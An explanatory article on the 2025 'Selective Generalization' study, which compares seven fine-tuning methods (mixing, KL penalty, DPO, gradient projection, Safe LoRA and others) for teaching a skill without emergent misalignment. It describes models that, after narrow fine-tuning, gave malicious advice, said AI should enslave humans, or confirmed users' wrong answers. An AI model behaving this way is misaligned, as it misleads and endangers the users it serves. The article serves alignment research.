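# The 2025 "Selective Generalization" study: fine-tuning for capability without emergent misalignment

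## The question the study asked in 2025

*Selective Generalization*, by Ariana Azarbal, Matthew A. Clarke, Jorio Cocola, Cailley Factor and Alex Cloud, compared seven ways of training a language model on data that teaches a useful skill but may also make the model behave worse elsewhere. They published the study on 16 July 2025 as a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work. They found a consistent trade-off between learning the skill and continuing to behave well. Mixing a small amount of good-behaviour data into the training did not prevent the bad behaviour, but a simple penalty for departing from the original model's answers on that data worked better than most of the more elaborate methods.

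The work came out of the spring 2025 round of SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which matches mentors with mentees for three-month projects. Cloud was the mentor and the other four were mentees. The SPAR demo day in May listed their project as "Gradient routing: theory and practice", after a technique that uses different data to update different parts of a network. The finished study does not test this technique and mentions it only as something to try next.

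### Fine-tuning and what it optimizes

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, then train it to act as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as medical questions with answers.

The usual training signal is the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a desired answer of N tokens, y₁ to y_N, it is

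L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts in small steps to reduce the loss, and p_θ is the probability the model gives to the correct token after the prompt and the answer so far. A correct token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss covers only the examples in the dataset, so two versions of a model can have the same loss but behave quite differently on other prompts, and nothing in the loss favours the better-behaved version.

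Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute, so researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. The model then computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 16, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, needs 131,072, less than one percent of that.

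### The insecure-code result

In February 2025, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow dataset can unexpectedly make it behave harmfully in areas the data didn't cover. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with programming, the resulting model gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

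*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on held-out tasks, doing so more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had a second model score each answer for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

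Three kinds of control model did not show the effect: those trained on secure code, those trained to comply with harmful requests, and those trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a security class. Betley and colleagues took this to mean that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples matters more than the code itself. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later weakened the evidence from the security-class control somewhat, finding that GPT-4.1 trained on that version does become misaligned when the test questions contain cues from the training prompts.

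*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that reported rates of misalignment depend strongly on the set of questions. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), insecure code causes emergent misalignment in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families only in the variants built for coding. But the phenomenon does not depend on one dataset. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used three new datasets to train small models that were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work. They produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the lowest rank possible.

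### Why useful data might do the same

Azarbal and colleagues studied the case in which training data is useful but may also cause misalignment. Developers can avoid insecure code, since no assistant needs to be trained on it. Training a model on oversight protocols or safety research could be useful, but documents about reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) may teach it to reward hack. The researchers also point to the Claude 4 model card, in which Anthropic reported that training on AI safety data had degraded alignment.

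They give three reasons to expect such trouble from data that looks harmless. One is that nobody can reliably predict generalization beforehand. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who study these models, and other kinds of generalization may surprise them too. This seems the best supported of the three reasons, since the cause of such broad generalization is disputed even in hindsight. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes it as contested, with rival accounts that each rest on different data, models and training set-ups.

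Data may also contain flaws that its makers miss, such as a reward function that a model can exploit in a subtle way. Azarbal and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that reward hacking learned in training can spread to worse behaviour outside it. They concede that their own experiments do not really test this case, because a person who looked through either dataset could guess fairly confidently what might go wrong.

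The remaining reason, which applies even when the data has no flaws, is that some behaviour is useful in one role and dangerous outside it. The study's example is a model that manages workers and might benefit from modest power-seeking in that job, though nobody would want it to seek power in its other work.

"Selective Generalization" cites earlier work by Cocola as an example of innocent-looking data. He had fine-tuned a model on "risky" economic decisions, and the model then preferred alternative media that promoted conspiracy theories. Datasets of this type consist of small forced choices. In an example from another team's *Interim Research Report*, the model must choose between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none, and answer with a single letter.

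A commenter under the post thought the description was too strong. The training file covered risk-taking in general, not just economic decisions, and its answers went against the usual advice to hedge one's bets. The model then picked a media option described as challenging mainstream narratives. On this reading, the data taught the model to be contrarian, so its choice was unsurprising. The objection is fair and makes the example much less strange. It weakens the broader worry less, because a developer who wanted a more risk-seeking model would still have changed its news preferences too, and the explanation came only after the result.

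### The objective

The post defines selective generalization as training on such data so that capabilities improve broadly while misalignment does not spread. A footnote allows a more abstract definition, which is controlling which traits of any kind a model carries beyond its training data. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses the term for a whole class of techniques.

The formal version starts from two distributions of data. T is the task, for example a set of maths problems. G lies outside the task and might include other kinds of maths as well as everyday questions. Each splits into a training part and a test part. The training part of T is the task data. The training part of G is the proxy alignment data, a small set of examples of good behaviour that covers only part of what one wants to protect. Three scoring functions, for task, capability and alignment, give higher marks to better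 answers. The aim is to use the two training parts to find a model that does as well as possible on three counts:

- task performance, the task score on unseen examples from T;
- capability generalization, the capability score on unseen examples from G;
- aligned generalization, the alignment score on unseen examples from G.

The last two both concern G, which lies outside the training examples, and this makes the objective hard to meet. A model that learns nothing beyond those examples would keep its alignment on G but gain no capability there, while one that generalizes freely may pick up the bad disposition along with the skill. The objective is to gain only the skill.

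Azarbal and colleagues plot task performance and capability generalization on a single axis for readability, since three scores would need a three-dimensional chart, and they say the distinction still matters. However, on the merged axis, a method that taught only the exact task could score the same as one that taught the task slightly less well but generalized to new problems.

By design, the proxy alignment data makes up less than 25% of the training data and does not robustly cover the contexts where the misaligned behaviour appears. In the experiment on agreeing with users' mistakes, for example, it consists only of corrections to wrong claims about capital cities. These limits are meant to make the conditions realistic. A deployed model encounters far more situations than anyone can write examples for, so a method that works only with full coverage would be of little practical use.

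The limit on coverage is easier to defend than the limit on the number of examples. A well-funded developer could produce more good-behaviour examples than the cap allows. But if generalization is as unpredictable as described in the first of the three reasons, money would not obviously help the developer know which contexts those examples should cover.

### Prevention, repair and forgetting

One could instead let the damage happen and fix it afterwards. By July 2025 other researchers had already realigned misaligned models, either with further fine-tuning or by steering, which means altering a model's internal activations. Azarbal and colleagues set themselves a different target: to prevent the misalignment before it arises, while the model still learns the task. (In their medical experiment the "task" was to give bad medical advice, so a successful method would produce narrow misalignment,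 with bad advice on medicine and good behaviour everywhere else.)

Later evidence suggests that the preference for prevention was sensible. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. The models passed the standard questions but could still give misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure code.

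The simplest prevention would be to stop training after the model has learned the task but before it becomes misaligned. In their 2026 article, Betley and colleagues looked for such a point by testing a Qwen coding model every ten training steps. Models trained on insecure code began to diverge from those trained on secure code in measures of misalignment at around step 40. Their performance on the coding task kept improving after that, so stopping early would sacrifice some of the skill.

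Emergent misalignment closely resembles an older problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. The field of continual learning has worked on this problem for years. Azarbal and colleagues say that emergent misalignment can be seen as the forgetting of alignment, and they borrowed one of their seven methods from that field. They doubt that the comparison fits completely, because continual learning mostly tries to preserve performance on narrow tasks, while alignment is supposed to hold across all tasks.

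How far the comparison with forgetting holds depends on what emergent misalignment is, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier alignment, which would be a kind of forgetting. But Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which had no alignment training to lose, and it too gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after secure code. They caution against relying on the exact figures, because the base model answers everything in code, which makes it hard to distinguish insecure answers from misaligned ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers further evidence against the forgetting account. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations before any fine-tuning. Removing those directions throughout training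 cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This looks more like activating something already present in the model than losing something. If so, a method designed to protect old skills may not address the cause of the misalignment.

The post also distinguishes its subject from ordinary misgeneralization, in which a model fails at the task it was trained for, as when an image classifier recognizes wolves by the snow behind them. A model trained on economic planning might produce excellent financial strategies but also develop a tendency to seek power that appears only in unrelated work, so tests of its planning would never reveal it.

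### How to read the plots

The main results are shown as Pareto plots, which chart two goals against each other. In the medical experiment, the horizontal axis shows alignment on general questions and the vertical axis shows performance on the task, so an ideal method would be in the top right corner. The original model belongs at the bottom right because it is aligned but lacks the new skill. Training on the task data alone moves it towards the top left, with better task performance but worse alignment.

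Most methods have a setting for how strongly they protect alignment. Training a model at each value of the setting gives one point on the chart, and the points together trace a curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model scores 70% on alignment and 70% on the task, and a second scores 60% on both. The first is better on both measures. If a third model scores 90% on alignment and 40% on the task, the choice between it and the first depends on how much task performance one would give up for alignment. A result is on the Pareto frontier if every other result on the chart that scores higher on one measure scores lower on the other.

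A method can therefore reach very high alignment and still be poor, if it hardly learns the task. The better method is the one whose curve lies further towards the top right at a comparable level of skill. A gap between two curves also means little when repeated runs of the same method vary by more than the gap, which mattered for one of the two experiments.

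## The seven training methods compared

Azarbal and colleagues give the loss or update rule for each of the seven methods in an appendix to the post. In the formulas below, T is the task data, A is the proxy alignment data, and L_CE is the cross-entropy loss defined earlier. In the medical experiment, A was about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers.

### Mixed fine-tuning

The simplest method pools the two datasets and trains on them as usual:

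L = L_CE(T ∪ A)

At each step the trainer draws a batch from the pool and adjusts the weights to make the written answers more probable. Every example counts the same, so the influence of the alignment data, A, depends on its share of the pool. If the pool held 900 task examples and 100 alignment examples, for instance, A would have a tenth of the influence. The only way to increase that share is to add alignment examples, but A is small by design in this study.

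An upweighted variant, which the study counts as part of the same method, gives the alignment data its own term:

L = L_CE(T) + λ L_CE(A)

Here λ sets the weight of the alignment loss. If each loss is an average over its own dataset, λ = 1 already gives the 100 alignment examples as much weight as the 900 task examples. The model may learn those 100 answers very well but little else about good behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues describe this as a form of Goodharting, in which a model fits a stand-in for the goal at the expense of the goal itself.

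### The KL penalty

The second method also adds a term for the alignment data, but that term compares the model with its earlier self and not with written answers:

L = L_CE(T) + β · E_{x∈A} [ D_KL( p_θ(y | x) ‖ p_ref(y | x) ) ]

E is the average over the prompts x in A, p_θ is the model in training, and p_ref is the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all outcomes i. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

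Suppose that only three tokens can come next. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and after some training on the task the fine-tuned model gives them 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The divergence is

0.60 ln(0.60/0.90) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.08) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.02) = −0.243 + 0.022 + 0.812 ≈ 0.59 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Most of the penalty comes from the third token, which was very unlikely before and is now fairly likely. With the reference model first, the same numbers give only 0.29, because the third token then has a weight of 0.02 in the average. The order in the appendix therefore gives a larger penalty for behaviour that the original model almost never showed, which seems right for emergent misalignment.

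Each training step needs the ordinary loss on some task examples, plus the probabilities from both the model being trained and the reference model on some alignment examples. Storing a second model would take a lot of memory, but LoRA makes this unnecessary. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2026) get the reference probabilities by switching off the adapter and running the same network again, although they compute the penalty on the task data rather than on alignment examples.

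β sets the strength of the penalty. At zero, the method is plain fine-tuning on the task, and at a very high value, the model can hardly change its answers to prompts like those in A. The penalty does not directly limit the model's answers to the task prompts, so the model has room to learn the task.

### KL and cross-entropy on the same examples

Mixing and the KL penalty can use the same alignment data, but they differ from the first step because the reference model did not write the answers in that data. A commenter under the post had expected similar results from the two methods and was surprised by the size of the gap. The commenter reasoned that a KL penalty should be much like a higher proportion of HHH examples, provided that the reference model had written the answers.

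At that point the fine-tuned model still equals the reference model, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The KL divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and it does not change the model's weights. Suppose the written answer in A continues with the second token. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53, and training on it raises the second token's probability at the expense of the others, even though the model has not become any less aligned and the second token may be another way to begin an equally good answer. Over many examples, the model picks up the style of that dataset, which may do little for its behaviour on other questions.

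Azarbal and colleagues gave much the same explanation in reply. They also admitted some problems with the HHH data, which consists of pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Some of the preferred answers are not very aligned, only better than the rejected ones. Mixing trains the model to imitate these answers, while the KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

If the reference model had written the answers, the commenter would have been close to right. The target would be the first token 90% of the time, the second 8% and the third 2%, and the gradients from these targets would cancel out on average at the start of training. In general, the expected cross-entropy on such answers equals a constant plus the KL divergence with the reference model first, the order that gave 0.29 above, so mixing would be a noisy form of a milder KL penalty. Azarbal and colleagues agreed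 that a rerun with such answers would be valuable, and Kaczér and colleagues later included a version of mixing that uses answers from the reference model.

The KL penalty can only preserve the reference model's behaviour. If that model already behaves badly on some alignment prompt, the penalty preserves that behaviour too, whereas training on a well-written answer could correct it.

### Constraining hidden layers

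A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns its input into a new set of numbers, the hidden representation. The third method compares these numbers between the two models:

L = L_CE(T) + β · E_{x∈A} [ (1/K) Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − hₗʳᵉᶠ(x)‖² ]

Here K is the number of layers, and hₗ(x) and hₗʳᵉᶠ(x) are the representations of an alignment example x at layer l in the fine-tuned and reference models. At each step, the trainer runs both models on the alignment examples and averages the squared distance between their representations across all layers. Like the KL penalty, this term starts at zero, grows as the model drifts from the reference, and is controlled by β.

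*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) gives the reasoning behind a similar penalty for image models. Two networks with very different weights can produce similar outputs, so the distance between representations should be a better guide to what a model has kept than the distance between weights, which an older approach kept small.

The experiments support this for image recognition. Ordinary fine-tuning on satellite photographs made one model's features worse for recognizing other kinds of images, by an average of 3.75 percentage points. With the penalty, they improved by 1.32 points, and accuracy on the satellite photographs fell only from 98.87% to 98.22%. That penalty used the satellite photographs, while Azarbal and colleagues apply theirs to separate alignment data.

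It is less clear whether the idea carries over to alignment. The distance treats all directions in a representation alike, so the penalty is large for a large change that never affects the output, but may be very small for a small change that turns a refusal into compliance. Another commenter made related suggestions, such as limiting the penalty to the dimensions that matter for the alignment data.

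### Gradient projection

Gradient projection adds nothing to the loss and changes the update instead. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and ordinary training takes a small step the opposite way. For this method, the trainer computes one gradient on the task data, g_T, and one on the alignment data, g_A. It then removes from g_T the part that lies along g_A:

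g⊥ = g_T − (g_T · g_A / ‖g_A‖²) g_A

Suppose a model has two weights, a task gradient of (3, 4) and an alignment gradient g_A of (1, 0). The dot product of the gradients is 3 and the squared length of g_A is 1, so the rule subtracts (3, 0) from the task gradient and leaves (0, 4). A small gradient-descent step using (0, 4) improves the task and, to a first approximation, leaves the alignment loss unchanged. The model never trains on the alignment answers directly, so it has less opportunity to copy their style.

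The method has no obvious setting for its strength, so it appears on the plots as a single point. A commenter noted that TorchJD, a library for balancing several losses, could be used to vary the weight.

In this example, the two gradients agree, so a step against (3, 4) would have lowered both losses, but the printed rule still removes the shared part. It would also turn (−3, 4), which conflicts with the alignment gradient, into the same (0, 4). The method in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) projects only when the gradients conflict, so it would leave (3, 4) unchanged. The stricter rule may have some merit, because a lower loss on a few hundred proxy examples is not the real aim, but it gives up a reduction in the alignment loss that required no trade-off.

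The rule also protects only the average loss over the alignment batch. If two alignment examples have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0) and the projected task gradient is again (0, 4). The step then lowers the first example's loss and raises the second's by the same amount. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), an early version of the idea, is stricter. It keeps each update at right angles to the gradients of the model's outputs on every stored example from the old task. That is safer, but it would take far too much memory for a large language model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses projection for the reverse purpose, to stop safety training from damaging general abilities.

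Another complication is that the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, can produce a step that is not orthogonal to g_A. The method in the appendix passes the projected gradient g⊥ to the optimizer, and adaptive optimizers such as AdamW rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size. Suppose g_A is (1, 1) and g⊥ is (2, −2), so their dot product is zero. If the optimizer halves the second number in g⊥, the step follows (2, −1), whose dot product with g_A is 1.

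The effect may be small in practice. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured it in three chat models they were training to refuse fewer harmless requests. After the rescaling, the component they had projected out came back at 3.6% to 4.7% of the gradient's length. Their measurement leaves out momentum, which can also bring some of that component back because it carries over gradients from earlier steps, and these were orthogonal to older alignment gradients, not the current one.

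### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a repair that makes no use of the alignment data. Many developers release both a base model and the chat model made from it. For each layer, Safe LoRA subtracts the base weights from the chat weights:

V = W_aligned − W_base

The directions in V define what Azarbal and colleagues call the alignment plane. Hsu and colleagues assume that these directions represent safety, and that a LoRA update becomes dangerous when it points away from them. They take the finished update ΔW for each layer and project it onto the plane:

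ĈΔW, where Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

They then calculate the cosine similarity between ΔW and its projection, which is 1 when the two point the same way. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, the projection replaces the original update. Otherwise the layer stays as it is. A higher τ changes more layers, which should make the model safer but may make it worse at the task. In their tests, projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a good balance.

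Because the inverse is slow to compute, Hsu and colleagues also offer a shortcut, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which takes 0.0086 seconds instead of 2.17. Unlike a true projection, the shortcut gives most weight to the parts of the update that lie where the chat training changed the model most. For a square weight matrix, the inverse in the exact formula exists only if V has full rank, and Ĉ is then the identity matrix, which leaves the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report good safety scores with both versions, so their code presumably computes something slightly different from the printed formula.

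Safe LoRA needs only the weights of the base model, the chat model and the adapter, so a developer can apply it after training, even to an adapter that someone else made, and try several values of τ without training again. But the developer can't choose what to protect, because V contains everything that the chat training changed, from answering in a conversational format to refusing harmful requests. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that V also contains some tendency to agree with users, in which case the projection would do little against sycophancy.

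### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two answers to each alignment prompt, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. The study adds its loss to the task loss:

L = L_CE(T) + L_DPO

L_DPO = −E [ ln σ( β [ ln p_θ(y⁺|x) − ln p_θ(y⁻|x) − ln p_ref(y⁺|x) + ln p_ref(y⁻|x) ] ) ]

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The inner bracket, m, measures how much more the model favours the better answer over the worse one than the reference model did. At the start, m is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Each step raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, by an amount proportional to β · σ(−βm). With β = 0.1, the σ factor falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.12 when m reaches 20, so pairs have less influence as the model gets better at separating them.

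Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to train models on human preferences. The usual procedure first trained a separate model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to maximize its scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. They showed that the loss above has the same optimum, and in their derivation β is the strength of that KL penalty. Its effect is less straightforward in the combined loss, which has no separate weight for the DPO term. A larger β strengthens the DPO term's pull in the first steps but makes it fade sooner.

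Unlike the KL penalty, DPO therefore influences training from the first step. Unlike mixing, it also learns from the worse answer in each pair, which helps when the preferred answers are only relatively good. But the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers, so it stays the same if both become less probable by the same factor. The pairs also provide richer data. The study controlled for the total number of samples when it compared DPO with the other methods in the medical experiment.

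### O-LoRA

The last method, orthogonal low-rank adaptation (O-LoRA), is the one that Azarbal and colleagues took from continual learning. Wang, Chen and colleagues designed it in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) for models that learn a series of tasks without access to the old data. Storing all the old gradients, as orthogonal gradient descent does, is impractical for large models. They argued that a LoRA adapter can replace those gradients because it records the main directions in which a task changed the weights. For each new task, they freeze the earlier adapters and train a new one, penalizing overlap with the earlier ones.

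Azarbal and colleagues treat alignment as the old task. They train one adapter on A and another on T. The columns of an adapter's tall matrix, B, are the directions in which it can change a layer's output. If the alignment adapter has columns aⱼ and the task adapter has columns tₖ, the loss is

L = L_CE(T) + λ Σⱼₖ (aⱼ · tₖ)²

An alignment column (1, 0) and a task column (3, 4) add 9 to the sum, while (1, 0) and (0, 4) add nothing. The setting λ controls how strongly training discourages overlap. The penalty is a softer constraint than gradient projection, since the task adapter can still use a shared direction if that lowers the task loss enough. The adapter can also reduce the penalty without changing the direction of its columns, by shrinking them and enlarging its other matrix to compensate.

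O-LoRA worked well in its original setting, a standard series of text classification tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the tasks one after another, then measured its average accuracy on all of them. Accuracy was 75.8% with O-LoRA, 66.4% with a new adapter for each task but no overlap penalty, and 43.7% with a single adapter throughout. Training on all the tasks at once gave 80.0%.

This method suits alignment less well than it suits classification tasks. In the original method, the old adapter contains what the model learned about the old task. A chat model, however, learned its good behaviour before anyone trained an adapter on A, and that behaviour is in the original weights. An adapter trained on a few hundred good answers contains only the changes needed to produce them, which may be mostly stylistic. If so, keeping the task adapter away from that adapter's directions would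 protect very little, which may be why the method did so poorly that the researchers left it off their plots.

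## What the experiments found

Azarbal and colleagues tested the methods in two settings. In one, a model learned to give harmful medical advice. In the other, a model learned to find greatest common divisors and, as a side effect, became more willing to agree with users' mistakes. They published most of the results as points on charts and gave few numbers in the text, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

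### Harmful medical advice as a task

In the first experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on harmful answers to medical questions. "Task performance" means how often the model gives bad medical advice, so a high score counts as a success. The researchers needed a behaviour that belongs in one context and does harm in others, like the modest power-seeking of a model that manages workers. They used bad medical advice as a stand-in because it is easy to score and tends to cause emergent misalignment.

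This experiment is an imperfect stand-in for the problem developers usually face, which is teaching a model a skill, such as writing good code, without also giving it a bad disposition. Here the wanted and unwanted behaviours are both harmful answers and differ only in topic. Separating them may well be harder than keeping a skill and dropping a disposition, and the method that does best at one task may not do best at the other.

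GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. For general alignment, the researchers used the open-ended questions from the original insecure-code study. For the task, they used eight reworded questions from a medical dataset and told the judge to consider only the medical advice. The original Qwen3-8B never scored below 80, so they made 80 the dividing line:

- general alignment is the share of answers to the general questions that score 80 or more;
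- task performance is the share of answers to the medical questions that score below 80.

This standard is stricter than that of Betley and colleagues, who counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* follows the same rule. An answer that scored 65 for alignment would count as misaligned in the medical experiment but not under that rule. The higher threshold catches milder problems but may also catch answers that are merely careless, and it means the rates from the two studies cannot be compared.

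The post's appendix puts the number of HHH answers in the proxy alignment data at 221, not about 300, apparently because this figure includes only unique examples.

### Results of the medical experiment

Mixing the HHH answers into the training data made the model slightly less aligned on general questions than training on the medical data alone. Giving the HHH answers more weight improved general alignment, but the model then learned less of the task.

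The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of the two scores, though both still involved a trade-off between them. Longer training with the KL penalty improved the trade-off further. Azarbal and colleagues don't explain why, but the penalty applies only to the alignment prompts, so extra training could keep improving performance on the task while the penalty limited changes to the other answers. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods on the chart, and O-LoRA did too badly to be included.

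Repeated runs of each method gave similar results, so the ranking is probably not due to chance. Separate work also supports the KL result. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes using a KL penalty to train models that give bad medical advice but answer general questions normally.

The slight harm from mixing is the oddest of these results. The commenter who was surprised by the gap between mixing and the KL penalty also could not see how HHH answers could make a model less aligned. The commenter asked what training on those answers alone would do, and suggested that any resulting misalignment might point to a fault in the experiment. In their reply, the researchers gave no result for such a run and attributed the harm to weaknesses in the HHH data, including its poorer answers.

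The strict cut-off makes this explanation more plausible. The original model never scored below 80, so a model that learned to imitate mediocre answers could fall below the cut-off without becoming malicious. The small drop in "alignment" may therefore be partly a drop in answer quality. Mixing in other alignment datasets did not have this effect, which also suggests that these particular examples were the cause.

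### Sycophancy from correct answers

The second experiment is closer to an ordinary fine-tuning job, because the task is a skill that a developer might want. The researchers trained a Gemma model from Google, with about 2 billion parameters, to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. (The post calls the model both Gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, which are the names of two different releases.)

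Some of the training examples were plain requests for a GCD. In the others, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a later study that adapted this dataset, gives an example in which a user studying number theory thinks that the GCD of 192 and 160 is 32. The assistant calls the user's reasoning "impeccable" and confirms the answer with Euclid's algorithm. It shows that 192 divided by 160 leaves 32 and that 160 divided by 32 leaves nothing, then praises the user again.

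The training data contain no sycophancy, because the assistant never agrees with a mistake. But a model could learn from them either to check the user's answer or simply to agree with it, since both give the same verdict on every example.

Training on this data alone made the model better at GCD problems and at mod operations, which give the remainder after a division. The dataset never mentions mod, but each step of Euclid's algorithm depends on it. This is the intended capability generalization. The model also became more sycophantic about GCDs, other maths, capital cities and medical advice. The effect was larger for other maths than for capital cities or medicine.

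The researchers measured sycophancy by counting how often the model confirmed a wrong claim, but only on questions that it answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. This separates sycophancy from ignorance, which matters with such a small model. It also means the set of test questions differs slightly between methods, because a model that has learned more maths is tested on more of the maths questions.

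A model can score low on this measure without correcting people. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports tests of inoculation prompting on a rebuilt GCD benchmark. This method asks for the unwanted trait during training and drops the request afterwards. Some prompts reduced agreement with wrong users by up to 55.3 percentage points, yet fewer than 0.6% of the responses in any condition contained a genuine correction. Many of the other responses were refusals, unusable or noncommittal. Such responses could account for some of the improvement that Azarbal and colleagues measured, since their score counts only confirmations.

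According to Wichers and colleagues, the original experiment also trained the model to write the user's messages as well as the assistant's. Marks, in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, calls this "almost always a mistake", because the aim is normally to teach a model how to respond to queries, not how to write them. Here the model was trained to write users who are never wrong, which might have made it more likely to agree with them. This can't be the whole cause of the sycophancy, because Wichers and colleagues trained a Gemma model only on the responses and it still became sycophantic.

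### Preventing sycophancy with capital cities

With only the capital-city corrections as proxy alignment data, gradient projection had the best result on the chart, although it had not stood out in the medical experiment. The KL penalty and the constraint on hidden layers also looked promising. Safe LoRA performed so badly that the researchers left it off the chart. They suspect that the alignment plane contains a tendency to agree with users, which would explain this failure but not why Safe LoRA also lagged in the medical experiment, where the test was much closer to the kind of safety the method was built to protect.

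The ranking of the methods is much less certain here. The researchers trained with six random seeds, and the 95% confidence intervals were wide for every method, even for plain training on the GCD data. With six runs, a standard 95% interval extends about one standard deviation of the individual runs on each side of the average, and halving its width would take about 17 runs in total. Azarbal and colleagues advise some caution about these results.

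The evidence is stronger for the KL penalty than for gradient projection. The KL penalty did well in both experiments, including the one with little variation between runs, whereas gradient projection's first-place ranking is based on a single chart with noisy results.

### Which alignment data helped

The choice of proxy data made a large difference in both experiments. In the medical one, the researchers also tried mixing in a more diverse safety dataset from Levy and colleagues (2022), which worked better than the HHH answers. Mixing's earlier failure was therefore partly due to the small HHH dataset. But the two datasets differed in more than diversity, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Azarbal and colleagues also don't say that the better dataset prevented the misalignment completely.

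The sycophancy experiment compared proxy alignment data from different subjects. Only data about greatest common divisors (GCDs) reduced sycophancy on GCD questions. The gains from methods that looked promising with capital-city data presumably came from questions on other subjects.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect a model with a few general examples of good behaviour. A developer who knows that the model needs examples of wrong GCDs could add them to the training data. The problem is harder for a developer who hasn't noticed that they are missing, and so has no particular reason to choose GCD corrections over corrections about capital cities.

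The researchers think "semantic distance", or how far apart two subjects are in meaning, helps predict whether proxy data will work, though they call the evidence for this anecdotal. They built a toy model to study it under simpler conditions.

### The coloured points

The toy task is to name the colour of a point in a square, where both coordinates range from −3 to 3. The correct colour depends on the point's position and on a trigger, a short string given with the point. The triggers fall into seven categories of 15 strings each, which are objects, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions, actions, foods and random strings such as "kf4w6ec". For the six categories of real words, the correct colour is orange in one part of the square and green in the other. For random strings, it is green or blue.

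The researchers first taught a small Gemma model these rules, using 12 triggers from each category and 20 points per trigger, or 1,680 examples in all. The model then got every answer right, including on new points and on triggers it had not seen in training. This was the "aligned" model, and its knowledge of the rules represented good behaviour.

Next they changed the rule for positive emotions only. They took nine triggers from that category, such as "happy", with 20 points each, and trained the model to answer blue instead of orange and orange instead of green. The rule for the other six categories was supposed to stay the same. The model learned the new rule, but its accuracy on all six other categories fell to zero.

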